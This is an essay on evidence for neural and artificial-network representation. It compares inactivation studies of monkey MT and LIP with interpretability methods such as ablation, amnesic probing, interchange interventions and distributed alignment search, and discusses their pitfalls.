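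In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) tested MT by stimulating it. Neighbouring MT cells prefer similar directions, so a weak current can excite a cluster of cells that mostly signal one direction, such as upward. When the researchers stimulated a cluster while a monkey watched the dots, the monkey chose the cluster's preferred direction more often, as if more of the dots had been moving that way. The rewards depended on the dots, not the current, so the monkey gained nothing by following the current. This is better evidence than a general disruption would have been, because the researchers could use the cells' preferred direction to predict which way the choices would shift.

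In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared the two areas by recording from each and then silencing it. They first measured how closely each cell's firing followed the monkey's choices when the stimulus stayed the same. This measure, choice probability, is 0.5 for a cell whose firing is unrelated to the choice and 1 for a cell whose firing predicts it perfectly. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not the nerve fibres passing between them, and used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the cells had stopped firing.

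| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

The monkeys could therefore apparently do without LIP, even though its activity predicted their choices better than MT's did. Performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced MT cells didn't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. Silencing LIP didn't bias the monkeys towards either answer or change how much weight they gave to early and late parts of the motion.

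Katz and colleagues used a second task to check that the injections in LIP had worked. Two targets flashed, and after a delay the monkey could look towards either for a reward. With LIP silenced on one side of the brain, the monkeys chose targets on the opposite side of space about 9 percentage points less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. The injections had therefore affected behaviour, though not judgements of motion.

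Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that the brain was compensating for the silenced LIP. Performance did not start out impaired and then recover, either within a session or from one session to the next. The LIP on the other side of the brain might have taken over, so in six further experiments they put both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP served. This made no clear difference.

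### Later experiments and the limits of a null result

An earlier experiment in rats had a similar result. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal area while rats accumulated evidence from sounds. Activity in both areas follows the accumulating evidence. Silencing the frontal area substantially impaired the rats' decisions about the sounds. Silencing the parietal area had little effect on these decisions, though it did affect free choices, as in the monkeys.

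Katz and colleagues had always placed a target, never the moving pattern, in the part of space that the silenced LIP cells served, and they noted that placing the pattern there might reveal more. Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested both arrangements in 2019, in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*. Silencing LIP impaired the monkeys' decisions more when the visual stimulus was in the affected region than when the targets were. LIP may therefore contribute more to evaluating what the monkey sees than to choosing where it will look.

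Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that silencing LIP biased monkeys' choices. The bias resembled a mild form of the neglect of one side of space that people can show after parietal damage. It wore off over about 30 minutes and also weakened over later experiments, so an average over long sessions, or over many sessions, could miss it. This doesn't fully explain the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues had looked for changes both within and across sessions and found neither. A bias against one side also doesn't establish that LIP accumulates evidence about motion, since disrupting a mechanism that directs attention or selects targets could have the same effect.

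In 2018, Shea cited Katz and colleagues as having undermined the importance of the LIP signal. That was reasonable at the time, but the later experiments make it more likely that LIP contributes to these decisions and that other areas can quickly compensate for its loss. The finding that choice probability is a poor guide to causal importance still holds, because LIP cells could predict the choice well by receiving it from elsewhere.

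A null result is more informative if we know how large an effect it rules out. A rough calculation from the statistics that Katz and colleagues reported suggests that their data are compatible with a loss of sensitivity of up to about 9%, but not with one anywhere near the 68.5% loss reported for MT. The silenced part of LIP was therefore not essential for this task in these trained animals.

We can't conclude that an intact brain doesn't use LIP. Suppose a later stage responds if either of two areas signals "left". It uses both signals, but we would have to silence both areas to change its response. A change in behavior can also mislead. Katz and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, which shifted choices by stimulating LIP with a current, might have activated connected areas too.

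### Harding's ablation test

Muscimol silences all activity in an area, including activity unrelated to the property of interest. Researchers can be more selective with artificial networks, where they can change any activation. Harding describes an ideal experiment.

Harding's example is the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave", perhaps because some layer represents whether each noun is singular or plural. Let h be the activation vector at that layer. The test then has five steps.

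1. Train several decoders to predict grammatical number from h. They should be accurate, and no more complex than what the later layers could plausibly compute. They stand in for the ways in which those layers might read the information.
2. Find a change a(h) that makes every one of these decoders less certain. In terms of entropy, H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) for each decoder g. If a decoder's confidence in "singular" falls from 95% to 50%, for instance, its entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit.
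3. Check that the change has left other information alone. Decoders for other properties, such as which noun is the subject, should make almost the same predictions from a(h) as from h.
4. Put a(h) in place of h, run the remaining layers and see whether the output gets worse. In the example, BERT should lose its preference for "waves".
5. Compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size.

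The third step is essential because the same vector can carry information about many properties. If the change had also scrambled the information about which noun was the subject, BERT would have lost its preference for "waves" even if it had never used this information about number. Nobody can train a decoder for every other property, so Harding recommends controlling for those that appear in plausible rival explanations and making the change as small as possible. If we can't remove information about one property without removing information about another, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

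Experiments on brains rarely come close to this standard. As Caitlin Mace notes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, interventions in the brain change several variables at once, and researchers can't hold the rest of the system constant.

Even in artificial networks, the usual method of removing information only approximates the test. It is called iterative null-space projection. The researcher trains a linear decoder, finds the direction w that it relies on, and removes that part of the activation:

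a(h) = h − (w · h)w,

where w has length one and w · h measures how far h lies along it. The researcher then trains a new decoder on what is left and removes its direction too, continuing until no linear decoder does well.

Removing the direction that encodes one property can disturb information about others. Suppose h = (2, 1), with number encoded along w = (1, 0) and another property along v = (0.6, 0.8). Removing w leaves (0, 1). The value along w falls from 2 to 0, as intended, but the value along v also falls, from 2 to 0.8. Either change might cause a loss of performance. The method can also remove too little, because it targets only what linear decoders can find. Non-linear decoders can often still recover the property, and perhaps the later layers can too.

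### Decodable information that networks don't use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. Removing information about parts of speech damaged BERT's ability to predict words much more than removing an equal number of random directions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although decoders could predict these boundaries from the activations. Across the properties they tested, a decoder's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much BERT depended on the information.

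In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on tasks where a particular property, such as the tense of a verb, did not help them find the answer. Decoders could still predict the property from the models' activations with accuracy well above chance. Such information may just be left over from the input. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but this is no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

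These results give good reason not to infer that information is used just because it can be decoded. They are weaker evidence that any particular piece of information goes unused. For example, the phrase boundaries in BERT might survive in a non-linear form, or a different task might depend on them.

### Networks that compensate

Artificial networks can also compensate for damage within a single run, before any retraining. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which the right continuation is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little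 took over the copying.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported a similar pattern for whole attention layers, where removing one made another contribute more to the answer. This happened even though the model had not been trained with random parts disabled, a technique engineers sometimes use that might teach a network to cope with damage.

Anyone who looked only at the final output would have concluded that the disabled heads were almost irrelevant. Harding suggests measuring the effect at each later layer by converting that layer's activations directly into a prediction of the next word. This can reveal the initial loss before later layers compensate for it. There is no equivalent method for the brain, although Jeurissen and colleagues could detect the recovery because it took minutes.

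Large effects also need checking. For example, setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and later layers may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size helps detect this problem, but it doesn't rule out a more specific artefact that researchers have found in subspaces.

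### The subspace illusion

In one form of interchange intervention, researchers replace the part of an activation that lies along one direction with the value it has on another input. If the model then answers as though it had received the other input, the direction may carry the information that the model uses, but this result alone does not prove it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A tiny network is enough to illustrate the problem. It receives a number x and has three internal units:

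- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0, whatever the input
- h₃ = x

The network's output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit, h₁, carries perfect information about x but has no effect on the output. The second unit, h₂, could affect the output but never varies, so in normal operation only h₃ transmits x to the output.

Now consider the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. When x = 2, the sum h₁ + h₂ is 2, and when x = 6 it is 6. To give the first run the second run's value along this direction, we add 2 to each unit:

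| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Run on 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Run on 2, value along the direction taken from 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The output is the same as for an input of 6, even though we never changed h₃. The unit that differed between the inputs had no effect on the output, which changed because of a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real language models, including the task with Mary and John. These directions are especially hard to avoid when researchers use an optimiser to search for the direction that changes the output most.

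In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They said that directions combining an inactive part with a part that has no effect can also arise in explanations that seem reasonable, including some that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attributed the real examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions, but thought the examples had been useful to the field.

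In the tiny network, the direction doesn't explain the network's normal behaviour, even though the intervention scores perfectly. But most directions in a real network have some component in the null space, so finding one proves little. A more useful test is to split the direction into the part that the next layer can read and the part that it can't, and then repeat the intervention with only the readable part. In the tiny network that part is h₂, which is 0 on both runs, so replacing it does nothing. If the effect remains when this test is run on a real model, the illusion is a much less likely explanation.

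### Is a used state more than a link in a causal chain?

John Krakauer and William Ramsey's essay *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* accepts that people have cognitive representations at a higher level of analysis, but denies that the usual evidence supports representation by neurons. Even a perfect ablation would not convince them, because the neural state it removes may be only a link in the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour. The essay also criticises Pohl and colleagues' use of information theory for repeating what they see as a common mistake.

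A rifle's firing pin illustrates the objection. Its position carries information about whether someone has pulled the trigger. If we remove the pin, the rifle doesn't fire, and if we push it forward, the rifle does. A jolt can even move the pin when nobody has touched the trigger, which looks like misrepresentation. The pin would therefore pass tests of information and use, but saying that it represents the trigger adds nothing to the mechanical explanation.

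In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording accept that activity could correlate with a feature and cause the relevant behaviour while being only a relay. They therefore also require that the state have a purpose and that it alone play its causal role. On their account, if either of two parallel populations is enough to drive the behaviour, neither can be *the* representation.

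This requirement seems too strong. A ship with two copies of the same chart has two representations of the coast, and losing one doesn't show that the other was never a chart. The accompanying demand for a specific account of how the state's correspondence with the feature helps produce the behaviour is more helpful. A list of what goes wrong when the state is missing doesn't provide that account.

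In an experiment described by Millière and Buckner, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's activations to indicate that a verb was inside or outside a relative clause. In "the skater that the officers love smiles", the verb "smiles" is outside the clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT treated it as inside the clause, it should be more likely to make the verb agree with "officers". The intervention is a partial test of the proposed content because it checks for a particular error that should follow from that content, in the same way that stimulating MT cells for upward motion should produce more "up" responses.

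However, a relay could produce specific errors too. Stimulating nerve fibres from one part of the retina can make a person see a flash in the corresponding place. A better test would change what the system must do with the information. Suppose a monkey has learned to look left for upward motion and right for downward motion, and the experimenter then reverses the rule. Exciting a group of cells that merely passes on a command to look left should still send the eyes left. But if the cells represent upward motion, and later stages combine this with the current rule, exciting them should now send the eyes right. A switch to the right would not completely satisfy Krakauer and Ramsey, who also want to know how higher-level computations use the state, but it would be hard to explain with a fixed chain of causes.

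In the brain, it is hard even to show that a state is an intermediary between stimulus and behaviour. Jones and Kording (2019) complain that neuroscientists routinely describe neurons as mediating between the two, although most of their tools are unsuited to showing this. Recording can show that a stimulus changes an area's activity, and silencing can show that behaviour depends on the area, but together they don't show that the activity that varies with the stimulus also drives the behaviour. The MT experiments are unusually convincing because stimulation links stimulus-related activity to behaviour.

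Krakauer and Ramsey are right that ablation alone does not establish content, but causal evidence can still be relevant to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) starts from the view, shared by many philosophers, that a state's content depends on its causal role in a working system, including what produces it and what it affects. If so, content depends on which algorithm the system carries out. The firing pin has no interesting role of this kind, because nothing in the rifle combines its position with other information to select an action. MT might have one, but to show this, researchers must also identify the other variables in the decision and show that they interact as the algorithm requires.

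## Matching a whole algorithm to internal processes

A proposed algorithm usually specifies how each of several variables depends on others, so we can use it to predict what should happen if we change one variable and let the rest of the computation run as normal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such predictions to define what it takes for a brain or an artificial network to carry out an algorithm.

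The main example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thinking. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Two squares and two smiling faces are alike, and so are a square with a diamond and a smile with a frown. Two squares and a smile with a frown are different, because only the squares match. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this task, but only with some explicit symbolic help.

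The obvious algorithm has three steps, each of which works like a logic gate. If A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects, and each is 0 or 1 for simplicity, then:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise
- C = 1 ("alike") if B₁ = B₂, and 0 ("different") otherwise

If a child uses this algorithm, something in the child's brain should correspond to B₂ and represent something like "those two faces have the same expression". A child who had memorised the answer for every set of four objects would not need such a state.

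### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small artificial network that does the task. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. As before, φ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer computes

h₁ = φ(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = φ(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = φ(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = φ(x₄ − x₃).

The second layer computes

k₁ = φ(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = φ(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = φ(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = φ(h₃ + h₄),

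and the output is

y = φ(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

An output of 0 means "alike" and anything above 0 means "different". If both pairs match, every unit is 0. If neither matches, k₁ and k₂ are 0, the weighted sum is −1.98 and φ turns it into 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. (With output weights of exactly −1, this would also be 0, and the network could not tell the cases apart.)

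The proposed match pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₂ with h₃ and h₄. B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal and 0 when they differ. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, which leaves out that level of detail.

We can test the match with an interchange intervention. On the input (1,1,1,1), every unit is 0 and the output is 0, which means "alike". On (1,1,1,0), h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. If we run the network on the first input but insert these values of h₃ and h₄, the second layer becomes (0,1,0,1) and the output rises to 0.01, which means "different". The algorithm predicts this because the intervention changes B₂ to 0 and leaves B₁ at 1.

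So far, h₃ and h₄ might just be carrying the answer "different" to the output. We can rule this out by inserting the same two values into a run on (1,0,1,1), where the first pair doesn't match.

| Original input | Normal output | Output after inserting h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0 | Algorithm's answer with B₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | 0 (alike) | 0.01 (different) | Different |
| (1,0,1,1) | 0.01 (different) | 0 (alike) | Alike |

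The effect of the same values depends on the first pair, as it should if they stand for a mismatch in the second.

More generally, let i be an intervention on the system, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ a translation from the system's states to the algorithm's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system if

τ(system after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

for every intervention under consideration. A match also holds only for a certain range of inputs. If this network's inputs could be any numbers, it would wrongly answer "different" to (200,0,1,0), because one mismatch is so much larger than the other. When a match is imperfect in this way, a state can misrepresent its input.

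### Variables spread across several units

Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of two units that help to compute whether p and q are both true:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network gives the correct answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for p. We run the network on p = 0, q = 1, but replace h₁ with the value it has when p and q are both 1. According to the algorithm, the output should now be "true", but it is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

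The guess fails because each unit carries a mixture of p and q. The weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so we can recover them by rotating back:

g₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
g₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

If we exchange g₁ instead of h₁, the output is 0.08, or "true", as predicted. The algorithm's variables correspond to directions in activation space, not to units.

Nobody can work out the right rotation from the weights of a large network, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find it.

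1. Propose an algorithm, and choose a layer and the number of dimensions to give each variable.
2. Take pairs of inputs and use the algorithm to work out the answer it would give to the first if one variable had its value from the second.
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, exchange the chosen coordinates, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. Repeat many times.
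5. Calculate the proportion of exchanges after which the two answers agree. The usual name for this score is interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task, with random vectors as the objects. The search found a rotation of the first layer that matched the algorithm perfectly, with a score of 1.00. When they searched through groups of individual units instead, the best score was 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73, where chance is 0.50. An algorithm that only stored the first object scored little better than chance. The scores are probably somewhat too high because they were measured on the same data used to find the rotations. However, the search found no match in small untrained networks, and had only some success in untrained networks with far more units than inputs.

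A perfect score can still suggest the wrong content. The team also studied a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word implied the second, again with a score of 1.00. But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so it apparently contained the two words, and later layers worked out the relation between them. The same test on the same-or-different network scored 0.51, so that network's subspace does seem to represent the relation itself.

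### Comparing algorithms in a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right about 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would always give the right answer.

| Algorithm's intermediate variable | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
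|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | At least 0.85 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| The pair of limits, stored as one interval | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the first leaves the check on the upper limit to the final step. The result favours states with contents such as "the price is above the lower limit" over a state that represents the midpoint. The rotation had 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so a good match for one algorithm would not be strong evidence on its own. The worse matches for the rival algorithms are more convincing, because the search could adjust just as many numbers for them.

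Sometimes the search fails. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for a carry in two versions of a model that added four-digit numbers. On problems the search had not used, exchanging the best candidate produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Perhaps neither version uses a carry, or the carry is in a form that no rotation can isolate. The second possibility is a reason to try more flexible mappings.

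### Why unrestricted mappings prove too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible mapping, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
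- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the mapping can act as a lookup table. Each input produces its own activation vector, so the mapping can assign any values of the algorithm's variables to that vector. After an exchange, it can translate the new combination of values into activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that we credit to the network, as a powerful decoder can also do.

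The theorem revives an old dispute about physical computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary objects carry out almost any computation, because we can always pair their successive states with the steps of a program. David Chalmers and others replied that the pairing must also respect the causal relations among an object's parts. But the theorem's mappings also pass causal tests.

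Geiger, Harding and Icard give a simple example of how strange such a mapping can be. Their circuit has two internal components. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, and no component checks whether the second pair matches. Yet D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂. To set B₁ to 0, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and change D₂ so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair doesn't match. If we allow this kind of intervention, the three-step algorithm is a perfect abstraction of a circuit that appears to use only one step.

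Sutter, Minder and colleagues also showed that researchers can find misleading mappings in practice. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they matched the three-step algorithm to an untrained network with a score above 0.80. They also matched untrained language models almost perfectly to an algorithm for a task like the one with Mary and John. In a network trained on the same-or-different task, rotations had given a good match only in the early layers, but the non-linear mapping gave a good match in every layer. Conclusions about where a variable is can therefore also depend on which mappings we allow.

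Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that these are cases of implementation in a minimal sense, because the mapping tells us how to control the system, but they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. This definition of implementation is reasonable, but too weak to determine content. If a state got its content from any algorithm we could map onto the system, we could choose one mapping to conclude that Alpaca represents the midpoint between two prices, and another to conclude that it doesn't.

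### Allowing only linear mappings

Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear mappings, such as rotations, for the same reason that they tend to prefer linear decoders. The results from language models give this restriction some support. As one model learned the task with names, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in line with its performance, whereas the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal justification.

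The restriction can exclude variables the network uses. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. They found that the networks encoded each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so no rotation can separate the two variables.

Linear mappings can also be too permissive, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. A language model may have one direction that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes a plural verb more likely. A linear mapping can combine the two into a single variable, which the researchers call a parasite feature. Exchanging this variable then makes the model appear to use "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", a rule that no competent model of English follows. They found this false rule in a language model using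 a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates.

In the tiny network that illustrated the subspace illusion in the previous section, the unit that changed the output was normally inactive. A parasite feature can instead exploit a direction that the model uses all the time. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) warns about interventions that push a network into unnatural states, but checking for such states won't always reveal a parasite feature, because the intervention may produce a state that is normal for some other input.

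The team's second case is more worrying because the algorithm was plausible. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, for which a benchmark of interpretability methods had proposed a carry variable. Rotations hadn't found one, but the slightly more flexible mapping did. A successful exchange makes the model add 27 and 64 as if there were no carry, and answer 81 instead of 91. Three further results suggest that the model doesn't normally use this variable:

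- Removing the two dimensions barely reduced accuracy, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. (Other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss.)
- Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. When the team examined a rule that the model they tested really follows, agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, a single direction did both jobs.
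- The same method could tie the carry signal to changes other than 10 in the answer, which would make no sense as arithmetic.

The third result suggests a control for any alignment search. Before accepting a match, researchers can run the same search on an algorithm that the system almost certainly doesn't use. If that algorithm scores just as well, the original match is weak evidence that the system uses the proposed algorithm.

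### Simplicity and new inputs

Another possible restriction is to prefer simple algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that people and artificial networks often learn compact solutions, so a compact algorithm may be more likely to resemble what the system does. But a simple algorithm is no advantage if mapping it onto the network takes an enormous codebook, so we should also count the complexity of the mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better score justifies. Evidence that some networks do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics also suggests that trained systems don't always find the simplest solution.

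A better test is whether the match holds for new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample and use it on other inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a non-linear mapping on names that were not in its training data, its score fell sharply, as we would expect if the mapping had memorised how to produce the right answers for particular names.

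Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether a match found on familiar inputs could predict when a model would fail on unfamiliar ones. In one task, the price check, they found the relevant variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using prices in dollars. They then gave the model prices in lira, took the state that should hold one of these variables and inserted it into runs on dollar prices that the model had judged correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm implied, they predicted that the model would get the lira question right.

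Each method's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For prices in lira, the algorithm-based method scored 0.856, the model's own confidence scored 0.631, and a decoder trained on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.627. Across five tasks, each with two kinds of unfamiliar input, the algorithm-based method did best in eight of the ten cases. It did no better than confidence on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where the researchers knew only a small part of the algorithm. Some states in early layers had high interchange scores but were poor predictors, so this test can distinguish candidates that an alignment search can't.

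These results are good evidence that the variables matter to how the model does the task. They are weaker evidence about which mappings to allow, because Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. The method also predicts only whether an answer will be right, and two different algorithms could lead to the same prediction.

### More than one match

Even sensible restrictions may leave several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that a network could contain several circuits, meaning sets of connected units that can reproduce its behaviour without the rest, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also found that more than one algorithm passed the tests of causal alignment, and that the same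 algorithm could match different subspaces.

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the features an autoencoder finds are not the only way to break down a model's activations. Retraining the autoencoder can change individual features, although the subspaces they occupy are more reproducible. Similarly, a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during a model's training while the components that carry it out change.

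Some of this variety is harmless. If two circuits contain copies of the same variable, both copies can represent the same thing. If one algorithm is a coarser version of another, as in the price task, we can accept both. But if the algorithms need different intermediate variables, the contents differ too, and this is a problem. Individual features are also unstable, which is a reason to be cautious about labels. A claim that a certain subspace carries information about bridges may still hold after a second training run, even if a claim about one feature in it does not.

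### Vector addition in the fruit fly

Neuroscientists have matched some algorithms to identified cells, though no alignment search in a brain has been as thorough as those in artificial networks. One of the clearest examples is the algorithm a fruit fly uses to work out which way it is travelling. The fly has compass cells that track which way it is facing relative to its surroundings. Knowing which way it is facing isn't enough for navigation, because a fly can walk sideways, and wind can push it off course in flight.

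*Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon, 2022) and *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space* (Jenny Lu, Rachel Wilson and colleagues, 2022) describe a circuit that solves this problem. The algorithm uses the fly's heading to form four vectors, which point to the fly's front left, front right, back left and back right. It adjusts each vector's length according to how the fly is moving relative to its own body, and then adds the vectors.

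For example, suppose a fly is facing north but moving east, to its right. The two vectors on its right might have a length of 1.5 and the two on its left a length of 0.5. The northward and southward parts cancel out, and the eastward part is

(1.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5) × 0.71 = 1.42,

so the total points east.

The cells represent each vector as a wave of activity across a row of columns in the fly's brain. If each column stands for an angle θ, a vector of length A that points in direction α produces activity that varies as

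A cos(θ − α).

The position of the wave's peak gives the vector's direction, and the height of the peak gives the vector's length. Adding two such waves produces a wave for the sum of their vectors. Cells can therefore add vectors by adding up their inputs in each column.

The researchers identified the cell types that carry the four vectors and the hΔB cells that receive them. The connections between these cells are offset across the columns as the algorithm requires. Lyu and colleagues showed tethered flies moving dots that simulated travel in different directions. The peak of activity in the hΔB cells followed the simulated direction of travel, even when the fly was facing another way. Lu and colleagues found that disrupting one of the cell types that carry the vectors made walking flies worse at tracking their position from their own movements.

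This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers could compare the algorithm with the wiring as well as with the activity. The wiring limits which mappings are plausible, much as allowing only rotations does in an artificial network. An interchange intervention would be a stricter test. Researchers would replace one population's wave with the wave it has during a different movement, leave the other populations alone, and check whether the hΔB cells signalled the predicted direction.

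Experimenters can sometimes use cruder interventions to learn how parts work together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. The relevant area of the cortex is active on both sides of the brain. After the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the correct pattern. After they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. This suggests that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

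### Burnston's objection

In the fly, different cell types carry out different steps of the algorithm. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, argues that we shouldn't expect this in general. He attributes to Shea, among others, a view he calls "algorithmic homuncularism", and objects to its claim that each content in an algorithm has its own distinct part of the brain and that the causal relations between these parts mirror the algorithm's steps.

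Burnston's evidence comes mainly from the prefrontal cortex, where many cells respond to mixtures of variables. A well-known study is *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), by Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues. Monkeys saw coloured, moving dots and had to judge either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. Individual cells responded to combinations of colour, motion, the cue and the monkey's choice. The researchers found a clearer pattern when they treated the whole population's activity as a point moving through a space. Colour and motion each pushed the point in its own direction, whichever one the monkey was judging, but it was mainly the relevant one that moved the point towards a choice. No separate group of cells received only the relevant evidence.

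Burnston concludes that the vehicles in such cases are trajectories of the whole population. He still thinks they represent features of the task, because different features affect the trajectories in different ways. But he denies that separate vehicles interact causally in a way that matches the steps of an algorithm.

He is right that the steps needn't take place in separate groups of cells. In the network that computes whether p and q are both true, each unit carries both variables, yet the algorithm fits perfectly. These mixed responses don't rule out a causal match, because we can change g₁ without changing g₂, and the output responds as it should if only p has changed. So the two directions can be distinct vehicles even though they share units. Shea himself suggested in 2007 that the vehicles in a network might be sets of points in its space of activations.

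Burnston's objection is stronger when the variables can't be separated even as directions. If every attempt to change the evidence about colour also changed the choice directly, there would be no good reason to treat evidence and choice as two steps. The recordings from monkeys can't show whether the variables are separable, since directions that are distinct in the data might still be inseparable in the circuit. Mante and colleagues also trained an artificial network on the same task, and its activity resembled the monkeys'. Researchers can change such a network's activity along one direction and see whether the effects match those of changing a single variable in the algorithm.

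## Using errors and illusions as evidence

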